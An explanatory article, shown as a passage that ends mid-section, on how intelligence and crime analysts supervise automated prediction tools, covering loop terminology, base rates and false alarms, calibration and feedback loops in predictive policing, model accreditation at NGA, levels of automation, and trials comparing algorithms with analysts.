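# Human-in-the-Loop Intelligence Analysis: How Analysts Supervise Automated Prediction Tools

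## What analysts do, and what keeping a human in the loop means

In human-in-the-loop intelligence analysis, software makes a prediction (a risk score, a crime forecast, a label on a satellite image, a draft assessment) and a person must approve it before it has any effect. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police departments use versions of this arrangement. The person is often an intelligence or crime analyst, and both professions are much older than the software.

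### The two professions

An intelligence analyst writes assessments for people who must make decisions about things they cannot see for themselves. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes this as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and interpret what it finds. A US official cannot sit in on another government's foreign policy deliberations, so the service recruits someone who can. The analyst then judges what a foreign government or group intends, what it is doing, and what that means for the reader's country. The best-known US example of such an assessment is the President's Daily Brief. Military commanders, cabinet officials and policy staff receive others.

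The intelligence cycle is the standard picture of how raw reports become such a judgement, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes it in six steps. Suppose officials want to know whether a country is about to attack its neighbour.

1. Planning: the officials' question becomes a list of things to find out.
2. Collection: a satellite photographs a barracks, an agent reports that the army has cancelled officers' leave, an antenna picks up radio traffic. All this is raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly.
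3. Processing: specialists decode, translate and format the material so that an analyst can read it.
4. Analysis: the analyst asks whether the agent was in a position to know, whether the army also cancelled leave before last year's exercise, and whether the three reports are independent of each other. Then she writes a judgement. This is finished intelligence, and it often includes alternative scenarios.
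5. Dissemination: the assessment goes to the officials who asked.
6. Evaluation: they respond, usually with more questions, and the cycle starts again.

Real work is messier than the diagram, which practitioners have criticized for decades. In the analysis step, a typical assessment rests its central argument on a few strong pieces of evidence, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a study by a US think tank and an Australian partner. Analysts mostly gather and weigh that evidence by hand, so they can miss a report that contradicts the argument.

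*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), divides the questions analysts face into puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, has a definite answer that more information can settle. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, has no answer yet, so the analyst can only predict. An analyst supervising software can check its answer to a puzzle against evidence such as a photograph, but for a mystery she can only examine the reasoning.

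Crime analysts do related work inside police departments, and some work for prosecutors and prison services. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Overview of Crime Analysis* reproduces the profession's own definition, which covers crimes, offenders, victims, disorder, traffic and police operations, but not laboratory work on evidence such as DNA. A detective may be very good at interviewing suspects but not know how to work with a dataset. CNA (2023), a US research organisation, describes the analyst as finding links between cases that the detective would otherwise miss. Typical products are a bulletin on a run of burglaries, a timeline, or the network charts that the College of Policing's *Intelligence management* guidance recommends to British forces for showing who is connected to whom. Tactical analysis, one of four types that HUD, the US housing department, lists in its guide, helps set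 short-term priorities for patrols and investigations. A crime analyst's readers may therefore act within hours, and their actions usually affect local residents.

### The tools they meet

Dstl's reason for bringing in software is that it would take millions of analysts to go through everything that drones, satellites, intercepts and public sources now supply. Five kinds of prediction tool come up repeatedly, where a prediction tool is software that outputs a score, forecast, detection or assessment about something the analyst does not yet know.

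- Place-based crime forecasts estimate where and when crime is likely. Analysts have long done this themselves; the Columbia Police Department's *Crime Analysis* page lists forecasting "the day, time, and place" of a crime among their duties. PredPol, a product that several US departments bought in the 2010s, automated the job by marking small boxes on a map for patrols to visit.
- Scores for a person estimate what an individual will do. In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending.
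- Object detection finds things in images. An imagery analyst might open a satellite photograph of a harbour in which software has already drawn a box round every ship it classes as a warship.
- Event forecasts concern what a government, army or movement will do next. The Special Competitive Studies Project imagines an analyst who uses a language model to help forecast Russia's next moves in Ukraine.
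- Machine-written drafts hand the analyst finished prose. The CIA's deputy director disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

These tools have spread quickly. In 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project found pilots and one-off experiments in US and Australian agencies, but nothing deployed at scale across the whole workflow. Defense One reported that the CIA alone had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

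### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a tool's output has no effect until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the tool acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the tool acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop it. If the person falls asleep, the action waits for approval when the human is in the loop but goes ahead when the human is on the loop.

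Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much control a human has over them. In-the-loop weapons fire only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons fire under a human who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons fire with no human involved. The report added that an on-the-loop weapon is effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited, which applies well beyond weapons.

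Usage varies, and the differences can mislead. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the phrase for any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, which covers a great many arrangements. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, go the other way and split the idea up with the help of computability theory. They ask whether the machine ever puts a "real query" to the person, meaning a question whose answer can change which outputs are still possible. This gives three set-ups:

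- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The output depends on the data alone, and the person can only let it through or halt it.
- Endpoint action has exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- Involved interaction has several, with no fixed limit, and work passes back and forth.

Their example is a route planner. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver, starting with the departure time. By the definition given earlier, an analyst who can only click "approve" or "dismiss" is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would class her as a trivial monitor, because nothing she knows can improve the answer. They argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, but that the more the work passes back and forth, the harder it is to say who is responsible for the result. Their argument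 is theoretical, and they did not test it on working analysts.

### Deciding, checking and answering for the result

"Human in the loop" combines three duties under one name: making the decision, checking whether the tool's output is right, and answering for the result if it turns out badly. Nothing in the arrangement guarantees that one person does all three, though people tend to assume so.

In an invented example, a border agency's software compares bookings with past smuggling cases and gives each traveller a score from 0 to 100. It raises an alert for any score above 80, and an analyst must approve the alert before officers at the airport stop the traveller. One night, the analyst has 150 alerts and about a minute for each. Her screen shows a name, a score and two buttons. She approves one alert, and officers hold the traveller for five hours. The software had merged the records of two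 people with the same name and date of birth.

The log shows that she approved the stop, so she will have to answer for it. But she could not check it, because the booking records were on a system she had no access to. It is not clear that she made the decision, since in practice whoever set the threshold at 80 had mostly made it months earlier.

An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's output. Here, that would mean dismissing the alert or asking officers to stop someone the software had scored at 30. The analyst had a button to dismiss the alert but no way to request such a stop, so the analyst could correct false alarms but not cases the software had missed.

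*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a study by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, adopts four conditions from earlier research for checking an automated output. The person needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. The border analyst could intervene but lacked the information to evaluate the alert. With a minute per alert and a supervisor watching the queue, the last two conditions would be doubtful too.

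Something similar happened in Australia between 2016 and 2019, when the Robodebt system compared tax-office income figures with what welfare recipients had declared. Discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but EDPS recounts that investigations found many processed them without a proper review, under policies and targets that rewarded volume. In EDPS's reading, staff could in theory override the system, but management's priorities kept them from doing so.

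Job counsellors in Poland had a similar problem from 2014 to 2019. They could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Chiodo and colleagues use a borrowed term, "moral crumple zone", for the position these workers were in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human in the loop can take the blame and so protect a faulty system, which stays in use.

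### Why keep a person there at all

The first argument for keeping a human in the loop is that analysts can have context that is missing from the software's data. An analyst may know, for example, that the cancelled leave coincides with a national holiday, or that the "gang associate" on a network chart is a gang member's cousin.

Deception by adversaries is another reason to keep a human in the loop, though a weaker one than it first seems, because people can be deceived too. An army that expects software to count its tanks can put out decoys and adjust them until the software miscounts. An analyst may be suspicious of tanks parked so neatly in the open. But in 1944 the Allies moored dummy landing craft in English harbours and fed Germany false reports through double agents, and Germany's human analysts believed in an invasion army that did not exist.

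Coups and surprise attacks are rare, so a tool has few past cases to learn from and is likely to be least reliable where the stakes are highest. According to EDPS, people often wrongly assume that a system will detect when a case is beyond its abilities and alert someone. It may register high uncertainty and continue anyway, unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over.

The two remaining arguments for keeping a human in the loop would hold even if the software were very accurate. The first is accountability. Human Rights Watch considered whether to blame the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, and found none of these options satisfactory. The second is rights. Many people think that nobody should be detained or denied a benefit unless another person has considered their case, and some laws now require this.

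Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human, including a "warm body" role, and distinguish correcting errors from accountability. The distinction is useful because a signature may be enough to settle who is accountable, but context, deception and rare events are reasons to have a person only if that person catches mistakes.

According to EDPS, adding a person to the process will probably not by itself stop a system from harming people or treating them wrongly, which is the main doubt about keeping a human in the loop. The check can also come too late, as when police stop a suspect the software picked out and release them after a person has looked at the case.

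Frequent agreement with a tool doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is deferring to it. EDPS reports that officers in Durham frequently followed HART's recommendation, although the decision was formally theirs, and treats this as a classic case of deferring to a machine. It may well have been, but a careful reviewer would also agree often with an accurate tool. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 90 times, a reviewer who caught half its errors and made none of their own would agree 95 times, and one who approved everything would agree 100 times. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know what they did in the ten cases where the tool was wrong, and agencies seldom publish that.

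### Analysts make mistakes too

Two failures in the early 2000s did lasting damage to the idea that analysts are a reliable standard for judging the software. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators found that US agencies had held relevant pieces of information but had not put them together. Skiadas (2025) reviews the literature on strategic surprise in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* and describes this as the common pattern, in which agencies often have the information but fail to synthesize it.

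Iraq was arguably a worse failure, because analysts did connect the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Before the 2003 invasion, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had no such stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had presumed the weapons existed, read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and played down evidence to the contrary. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, CIA analysts thought they were parts for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets.

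Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Even honest, diligent analysts can fall into it, because reports arrive a few at a time, each one looks compatible with the existing view, and the analyst may never review them all together. After Iraq, US agencies put more weight on written procedures meant to counter this bias, such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each piece of evidence against every explanation.

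So both the analyst and the software can be wrong, and Dstl warns that bias in AI is hard to unpick. Human review can still work if they make different mistakes, because then each has a chance of catching the other's. But they may make the same mistakes, because software trained on earlier analysts' labels can pick up those analysts' assumptions, and a reviewer who shares them will find its output convincing. If a tool had learned from the CIA's reading of the aluminium tubes, it would probably have flagged the next shipment as centrifuge parts, and the analyst on duty would probably have approved the alert.

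## How a prediction tool turns data into scores and alerts

Someone records events, a model turns the records into a score, and the software raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. The analyst usually comes in after these steps, and the more of them she can see, the better she can check the alert.

### From a burglary report to a box on a map

Suppose a police department uses software to forecast burglaries. The software divides the town into 2,000 boxes, each about 150 metres across, and every Monday it marks 20 of them for extra patrols. A crime analyst looks over the map before it goes out.

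The software starts from burglary reports. Each has an address, an offence type and a time, and any of these may be wrong. For example, a family back from two weeks' holiday can't say which night the burglar came, so the officer enters a guess. The analyst can correct a report, but neither she nor the software has any record of burglaries that nobody reported.

Next comes the model. A burglary raises the risk of another one nearby for some weeks, partly because burglars go back to places they know. A self-exciting model expresses this as a formula in which each crime temporarily raises the expected rate of further crimes, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. PredPol's developers published a version of it, which police later tried out against their own crime analysts. The rate for one box is:

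rate = μ + sum of θω · exp(−ω × time since each past crime)

Here μ is the background rate, which the box would have with no recent crime. The parameter θ is the average number of further burglaries that each burglary directly sets off, and ω controls how fast this effect fades. The software fits all three to past records.

In a box with a background rate of 0.20 burglaries a week, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.5, one burglary immediately raises the rate to 0.35 a week. A week later, that burglary still adds 0.3 × 0.5 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.09, so the rate is about 0.29. If there are no more burglaries, the rate will fall to about 0.22 by the time the burglary is four weeks old.

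The 0.29 is the box's score, and it works out to a 24% chance of at least one burglary in the next seven days, compared with 18% if the recent burglary had not happened. Even if the model is exactly right, a box like this will have no burglary in about three weeks out of four. An analyst who hears that the patrols found nothing therefore learns very little about whether the forecast was good.

This formula is simple enough to work through by hand, and software could easily show the analyst which past burglary had raised a score. A score from a neural network that finds ships in satellite images is much harder to explain, because the network calculates it using millions of learned numbers. The burglary formula doesn't account for arrests, though, so an analyst who knows that detectives recently arrested the burglar has a good reason to override its forecast.

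The last step is to apply the threshold, the lowest score that triggers an alert. This department has enough patrols for 20 boxes, so its threshold is the 20th-highest score. If that score is 0.290 and the next is 0.288, the first box is red on the map and the second is blank. The analyst sees no difference between a box that just missed the threshold and one where nothing has happened for years. She can question the 20 red boxes but is unlikely to think of questioning the other 1,980.

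### Checking scores against what happened

A tool is calibrated when events happen about as often as it predicts. To check this, the department would collect several hundred cases in which the software gave a box about a 24% chance and count how many of those boxes had a burglary that week. If only 10% did, those scores are too high. An analyst can't judge calibration from one box or from memory of a few bad weeks, so someone has to store the scores, including those below the threshold, along with the outcomes.

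Software that gave every box the town's average would be well calibrated, though, and still useless, because it wouldn't tell the patrols where to go. Many scores also aren't probabilities. At the border agency described earlier, a score of 80 could mean that one in a hundred of the travellers who get it is a smuggler, or that half of them are.

A tool can also lose its calibration when it moves to a new place. Suppose customs officers train software on containers from one port, where 10% hold contraband, and a score of 50% is accurate there. The evidence behind that score has raised the odds from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. At a second port, only 1% of containers hold contraband, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The same ninefold increase takes them to 1 to 11, or about 8%, but the screen still shows 50%.

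A tool can also lose accuracy while it stays in the same place. This is called drift, and it happens when conditions change from those in the data the model learned from. For example, if the police let people report burglaries online, reports may rise by a third with no extra burglaries, and scores will rise with them. The analyst sees more high scores and can't tell from the map what caused them. But she probably knows about the new online form, and the software's developer may not.

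### When a forecast produces its own evidence

Recorded crime depends partly on where police look, so sending them where a forecast predicts crime can change the data used in the next forecast. This feedback loop is easiest to see with drug offences, most of which become known only because an officer finds them.

In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 100 drug offences a week. Police record 5 in a district without extra patrols and 15 in a district with them. In the first week, police happen to record 6 offences in district A and 5 in district B, so the software sends the extra patrols to A. The next week, they record 15 in A and 5 in B. This looks like strong evidence that A has more crime, so the software sends the patrols there again, and it will keep doing so.

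An analyst who checked this forecast against the records would find it accurate, because police recorded the most crime where the software had predicted it. The calibration check fails here because it relies on the same records. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police mainly to non-white and low-income neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates showed that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

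Burglary forecasts are less exposed to this problem because victims report most burglaries themselves, but they can have the opposite one. If patrols deter burglars from a box, few burglaries occur there, and a correct forecast looks wrong. To tell the difference, a department would need to leave some randomly chosen high-scoring boxes without extra patrols and compare them with the others, which would be awkward to explain to residents.

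### Why most alerts are false when the target is rare

Burglaries are common enough for a forecast to be right fairly often. Intelligence agencies tend to look for much rarer things, so it is crucial to know the base rate, which is how common the target is in the population searched, before considering any other evidence.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people pass through a country's airports in a month and 100 of them are couriers for a smuggling network. Software catches 99% of the couriers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 couriers and 9,999 of the other 999,900 travellers, for a total of 10,098 alerts. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 99% of the time, because only about 1% of the alerts are real.

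At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes 1,683 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Suppose the reviewers are fairly good and approve 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. Of the 1,089 people still flagged, 89, or about 8%, would be couriers. Officers who acted on these analyst-approved alerts would stop about 11 innocent travellers for every courier.

If the agency raised the threshold instead, the software would flag fewer innocent people but miss more couriers. The first row of this table shows the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for the same software.

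| Threshold | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1,683 hours |
| Middle | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 182 hours |
| High | 60 | 100 | 38% | 27 hours |

The best row depends on how bad it is to miss a courier and on what happens to the people flagged. The high threshold looks sensible if couriers carry cigarettes, but missing 40 of them is probably unacceptable if they carry bomb parts.

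With the low threshold, reviewers spent 1,683 hours and ended up with 89 couriers among 1,089 people. The middle threshold gives almost the same result before any review, with 90 couriers among 1,090 people (middle row). In this example, a year of human review improves the results no more than raising the threshold from low to middle. Reviewers could do better if they had information that the score leaves out, which they might get by calling the hotel where the traveller claims to be staying.

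### The dispute over predicting terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies considered searching large databases for signs of future attacks. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail. They accepted tracing links outward from a known suspect but objected to what they called predictive data mining, in which investigators look for statistical patterns in data about everybody and treat a match as grounds for suspicion.

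They argued in part that there were too few major terrorist attacks for a model to learn from. Models for credit card fraud use many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas a major terrorist attack happened once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently. Agencies could flag anything unusual instead, but then terrorists could avoid attention by acting as normally as possible.

The rest of the problem was the low base rate of terrorists in the population. A search with 99% accuracy over nearly 300 million Americans would flag about 3 million as potential terrorists, nearly all of them innocent. Jonas and Harper noted that marketers accept false positive rates above 90% because a wasted leaflet costs perhaps a dollar. Investigating an innocent person costs far more, infringes their liberties, and takes agents away from real leads.

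Their real-life example was a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, made soon after the attacks. Asher searched for people in America with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. The 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that over 99% of the list was wrong, even though Asher made it when the attackers and their methods were already known.

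They judge the arithmetic a little harshly. Five in 1,200 is one in 240, whereas a person picked at random from the US population would have had about a one in 16 million chance of being a hijacker. That would narrow a search enormously. But they are right about hindsight, which makes it impossible to say how the method would have done in August 2001.

Old-fashioned work on known suspects might have done better. The CIA had known about two of the later hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, since early 2000. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, as a routine lead with a 30-day limit. Al-Hazmi's name was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer number. This kind of search works so much better partly because the base rate of terrorists is far higher among the flatmates of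 a known al-Qaeda member than among 300 million people, where terrorists are extremely rare.

Kim Taipale, who ran a policy research centre, answered them before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2007. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that screening everyone once for something very rare produces mostly false positives. In his own example, a 99.9% accurate tool looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people flags 2,997 of them along with about 300,000 innocent people. He replied that nobody would build a real system that way.

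A real system, he said, would work in stages. It might first search all frequent-flyer accounts for those shared by several people, then keep only the ones linked to a suspect, for example by a phone number that suspected terrorists had used. People would look more closely only after this filtering, with a warrant where the law required one. Because there are few past attacks to learn from, models could learn to recognise the much more common events that tend to precede one, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases.

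Taipale also thought it a mistake to treat the tool's output as a yes or no when it could rank cases. In the airport example, analysts with time for only 160 cases will find one or two couriers if they pick at random from the low-threshold queue, but 60 if they take the highest scores. A list on which most people are innocent can therefore be very useful, as long as the only consequence of being on it is that an analyst reads a file. Taipale insisted that data mining be used only to suggest further inquiry, never as proof of guilt or as an automatic trigger for serious consequences.

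The two sides agreed more than they appeared to at the hearing. Taipale quoted a March 2006 blog post in which Jonas had called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas to look into first.

Evidence was the weak point of Taipale's case for screening in stages. The results he cited came from research models, and he told the senators that real systems needed more study. Stages also help less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a second team, as good as the first, reviewed the 1,089 travellers the first team had flagged. If the two teams' errors were unrelated, the share of real couriers among those flagged would rise from 8% to about 45%. But the innocent travellers flagged by the first team are the ones who looked most like couriers, and the second team would probably flag many of them too.

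Harper (2007) told the committee, in written answers a week after the hearing, that secrecy made it hard for outsiders to know which government programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked (*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*).

The argument about missing examples has probably weakened since then, because a language model can read a case file without having trained on thousands of past attacks. The argument about false alarms still applies, because it depends only on the base rate and the error rates, however the model was built.

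### How agencies test models before analysts use them

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US military and other agencies, has the best-documented testing programme. Its process is similar to the one in the burglary example. People label objects in images, a model learns from the labels, and the model then detects objects in new images. NGA's main system for this is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project.

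There are too many detections for analysts to check them all by hand. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech he gave as NGA's director, Whitworth (2025) spoke of millions of detections a day. If 1% of one million were wrong, that would be 10,000 mistakes daily. In *National Security Space Programs*, testimony to Congress, NGA's deputy director Markham (2026) said that by March 2026 Maven had more than 30,000 active users and automated tools were doing about 30% of basic analytic work. He also said that Maven had, in some cases, cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80%, but he gave no figure for how often the detections were right.

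The detections may also create a feedback loop. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that the agency uses its analytics to alert both analysts and the people and systems that collect imagery. If the software finds something interesting at a port, satellites may therefore collect images of that port more often, which will produce more detections.

NGA (2024) announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Accreditation is a review of how a team developed and tested its model and how robust those procedures are. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth wanted everyone to meet the same standards on accuracy, location errors, and especially "distinction", which in targeting means telling combatants from civilians, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. The trade publication SpaceNews reported that many details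 were still undecided at that stage.

By May 2025, NGA had worked out criteria for its model card, a document that typically describes what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. NGA had also accredited its first two models, one used by Maven and the other developed by another intelligence agency. Whitworth invited others to apply and promised a quick process.

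A year later, NGA was running a "computer vision model accreditation campaign" for companies, with a process that takes 90 days, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could give companies an advantage when they bid for government contracts, so the programme had grown from a pilot into something closer to a route to market. None of these announcements includes a pass mark or an error rate.

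NGA's new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that the agency was finalising a framework that would cover AI governance. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) quotes her as saying that humans would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", which suggests that they won't be in the loop on every decision. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has built a computing environment to test the models it uses for jobs such as satellite tasking, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*.

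Accreditation can catch a badly built model, but a good test result may still mislead an analyst about the alerts she will get. Suppose testers use 1,000 images that contain a missile launcher and 1,000 that don't. A model that catches 99% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other images raises 1,000 alerts, and 990 of them are real. If only one in 10,000 of the images analysts later search contains a launcher, about 1% of the model's alerts will be real, even though its error rates haven't changed. To judge how likely an alert is to be real, the analyst needs the error rates from the test and an estimate of how rare launchers are in the images she searches.

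A test also can't cover what an adversary does afterwards. Whitworth warned in 2024 that clever adversaries would try to confound both the training data and the models. GovCIO Media quotes him as trusting veterans with 10 to 40 years of experience to notice this quickly and have the model recalibrated. That is reasonable as long as the veterans keep looking at the images. But SpaceNews reported that by 2026, NGA's analysts were leaving more of the initial detection to software so they could concentrate on interpretation. An analyst who works mainly from detections can spot a decoy that the software labelled as a tank, but she is much less likely to find a real tank that it missed, because nothing prompts her to open that image.

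## Which judgements go to the machine and which to the analyst

An imagery analyst who opens only the pictures that software has flagged lets the software decide which pictures are worth opening, but makes the other judgements herself. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both her and a colleague who opens every picture. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms needed finer distinctions, and the ones they developed suit intelligence work fairly well.

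### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, divided such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For the levels they used a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in the 1970s for remote-controlled undersea vehicles:

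1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
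10. It acts and ignores the person.

The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6.

In the earlier example, officials want to know whether a country is about to attack its neighbour. Suppose 4,000 reports a day bear on the question and software picks out 60 for the analyst. At a moderate level of automation, the software highlights those 60 and leaves the others in the list. At a high level, it hides the others, and if the report about cancelled leave is among them, she won't know it exists.

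In the analysis stage, software might only sort the 60 reports by date. At a higher level of automation, it might detect that three of them come from the same agent and calculate a 30% chance of an attack within a month.

There are two decision stages, because the analyst decides what to tell the minister and the minister decides what to do about it. Software could offer the analyst three possible conclusions (level 3) or one (level 4). British and American analysts traditionally say what is likely to happen and leave policy to their readers. Software that drafted "evacuate the embassy" would therefore go beyond the analyst's own role.

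The last stage is delivery. An agency is at level 5 if it sends the assessment only after the analyst signs it, and at level 6 if it sends updates to the minister's tablet after an hour unless the analyst objects. If the minister can ask a chatbot about the latest reporting, the agency is at level 7 or 8, because the minister may read an answer before any analyst does.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing each level of automation by its effect on people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill. After that, the designer should consider how reliable the software is and how much harm a wrong action would do. They generally advised automating the first two stages heavily if the software is reliable, and keeping the automation of decisions low where mistakes would be very harmful. NGA's arrangement, in which software does more of the initial detection and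 people interpret the results, is close to this. But if a filter removes a report at the start, a minister can't make up for the loss, even with complete freedom to decide.

### Formulas against experts

The scheme helps an agency describe how it divides judgements between analysts and machines, but the agency also needs to know which of the two makes better judgements. Psychologists have studied this since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, such as whether a student would pass or a parolee would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all the studies.

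William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison between formulas and experts with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience made little difference. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though an interview would seem to give them an advantage.

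Part of the explanation is consistency. A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, and it weights each fact by how well that fact predicted past outcomes.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and someone then learns that he has broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data, but anyone can see that he won't go. A good override rests on a fact that is certain, missing from the formula and obvious in its effect. The recent arrest of a neighbourhood's burglar justifies overriding a burglary forecast. An impression that a traveller seemed nervous usually isn't enough, because innocent travellers are nervous too. Meehl and two colleagues warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula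 find too many exceptions.

All this evidence comes from fields with many similar cases and known outcomes. Crime analysts have those, but an analyst judging whether a particular army will invade doesn't.

### Crime maps in Los Angeles and Kent

In the best-known direct test on working analysts, Mohler, Short and colleagues compared the self-exciting model described earlier with police crime analysts' maps (*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, 2015). For each 12-hour shift, the algorithm and the analyst each picked twenty boxes in a police division.

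The researchers first compared the accuracy of the algorithm's maps with that of the analysts' maps. In Kent, England, officers received neither map, so the researchers could count the crimes that fell in each map's boxes over 58 days. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received one of the maps each day. Their patrols might deter the crime it predicted and make a good forecast look wrong, so the researchers scored each map only on days when officers had the other one. Across the sites, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'.

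The second test measured whether the maps reduced crime. On 510 days in total across three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw each morning decided whether officers would get the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and the officers didn't know that there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box" when they had time. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime programmes, reports 7.4% less crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol with the algorithm's maps than with the analysts'. Mohler and colleagues instead report 7.4% as the effect of patrol time on the algorithm's days. They found that patrols on the analysts' days had less than half that effect, which was not statistically significant. Finding a significant effect for only one kind of map doesn't establish that the two effects differ, so the accuracy result from the first test is stronger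 evidence than this one.

Even the accuracy result comes from only two analysts, one in Kent and one in Southwest, who may have been unusually good or bad. All five academics on the paper also had a financial interest in the result, since they held stock in PredPol, which two of them had co-founded. The other two authors worked for the police forces where the trials took place. The academics disclosed their stock, and randomization makes it harder to bias a result, but a repeat by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

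RAND, an outside research organisation, ran a separate trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. It reported in 2014 that property crime did not fall by a statistically significantly larger amount in districts using a predictive model than in districts using ordinary hotspot maps. The trial shows that a forecast may have little effect if nobody changes the patrols, but it was small and some commanders didn't follow the plan, so it doesn't show that the model was useless.

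Neither trial had an analyst edit the algorithm's map, which is what human-in-the-loop policing would mean. Analysts would have had changes to make, because they and the algorithm mostly picked different streets. Only 9% of the boxes overlapped in Southwest, and about 14% in Kent. Some of the analysts' streets had crime that the algorithm had missed.

### Forecasting world events

Intelligence analysts forecast better than their reputation after Iraq suggests. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what actually happened. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. A forecaster who gave every event the same average probability would explain none of it.

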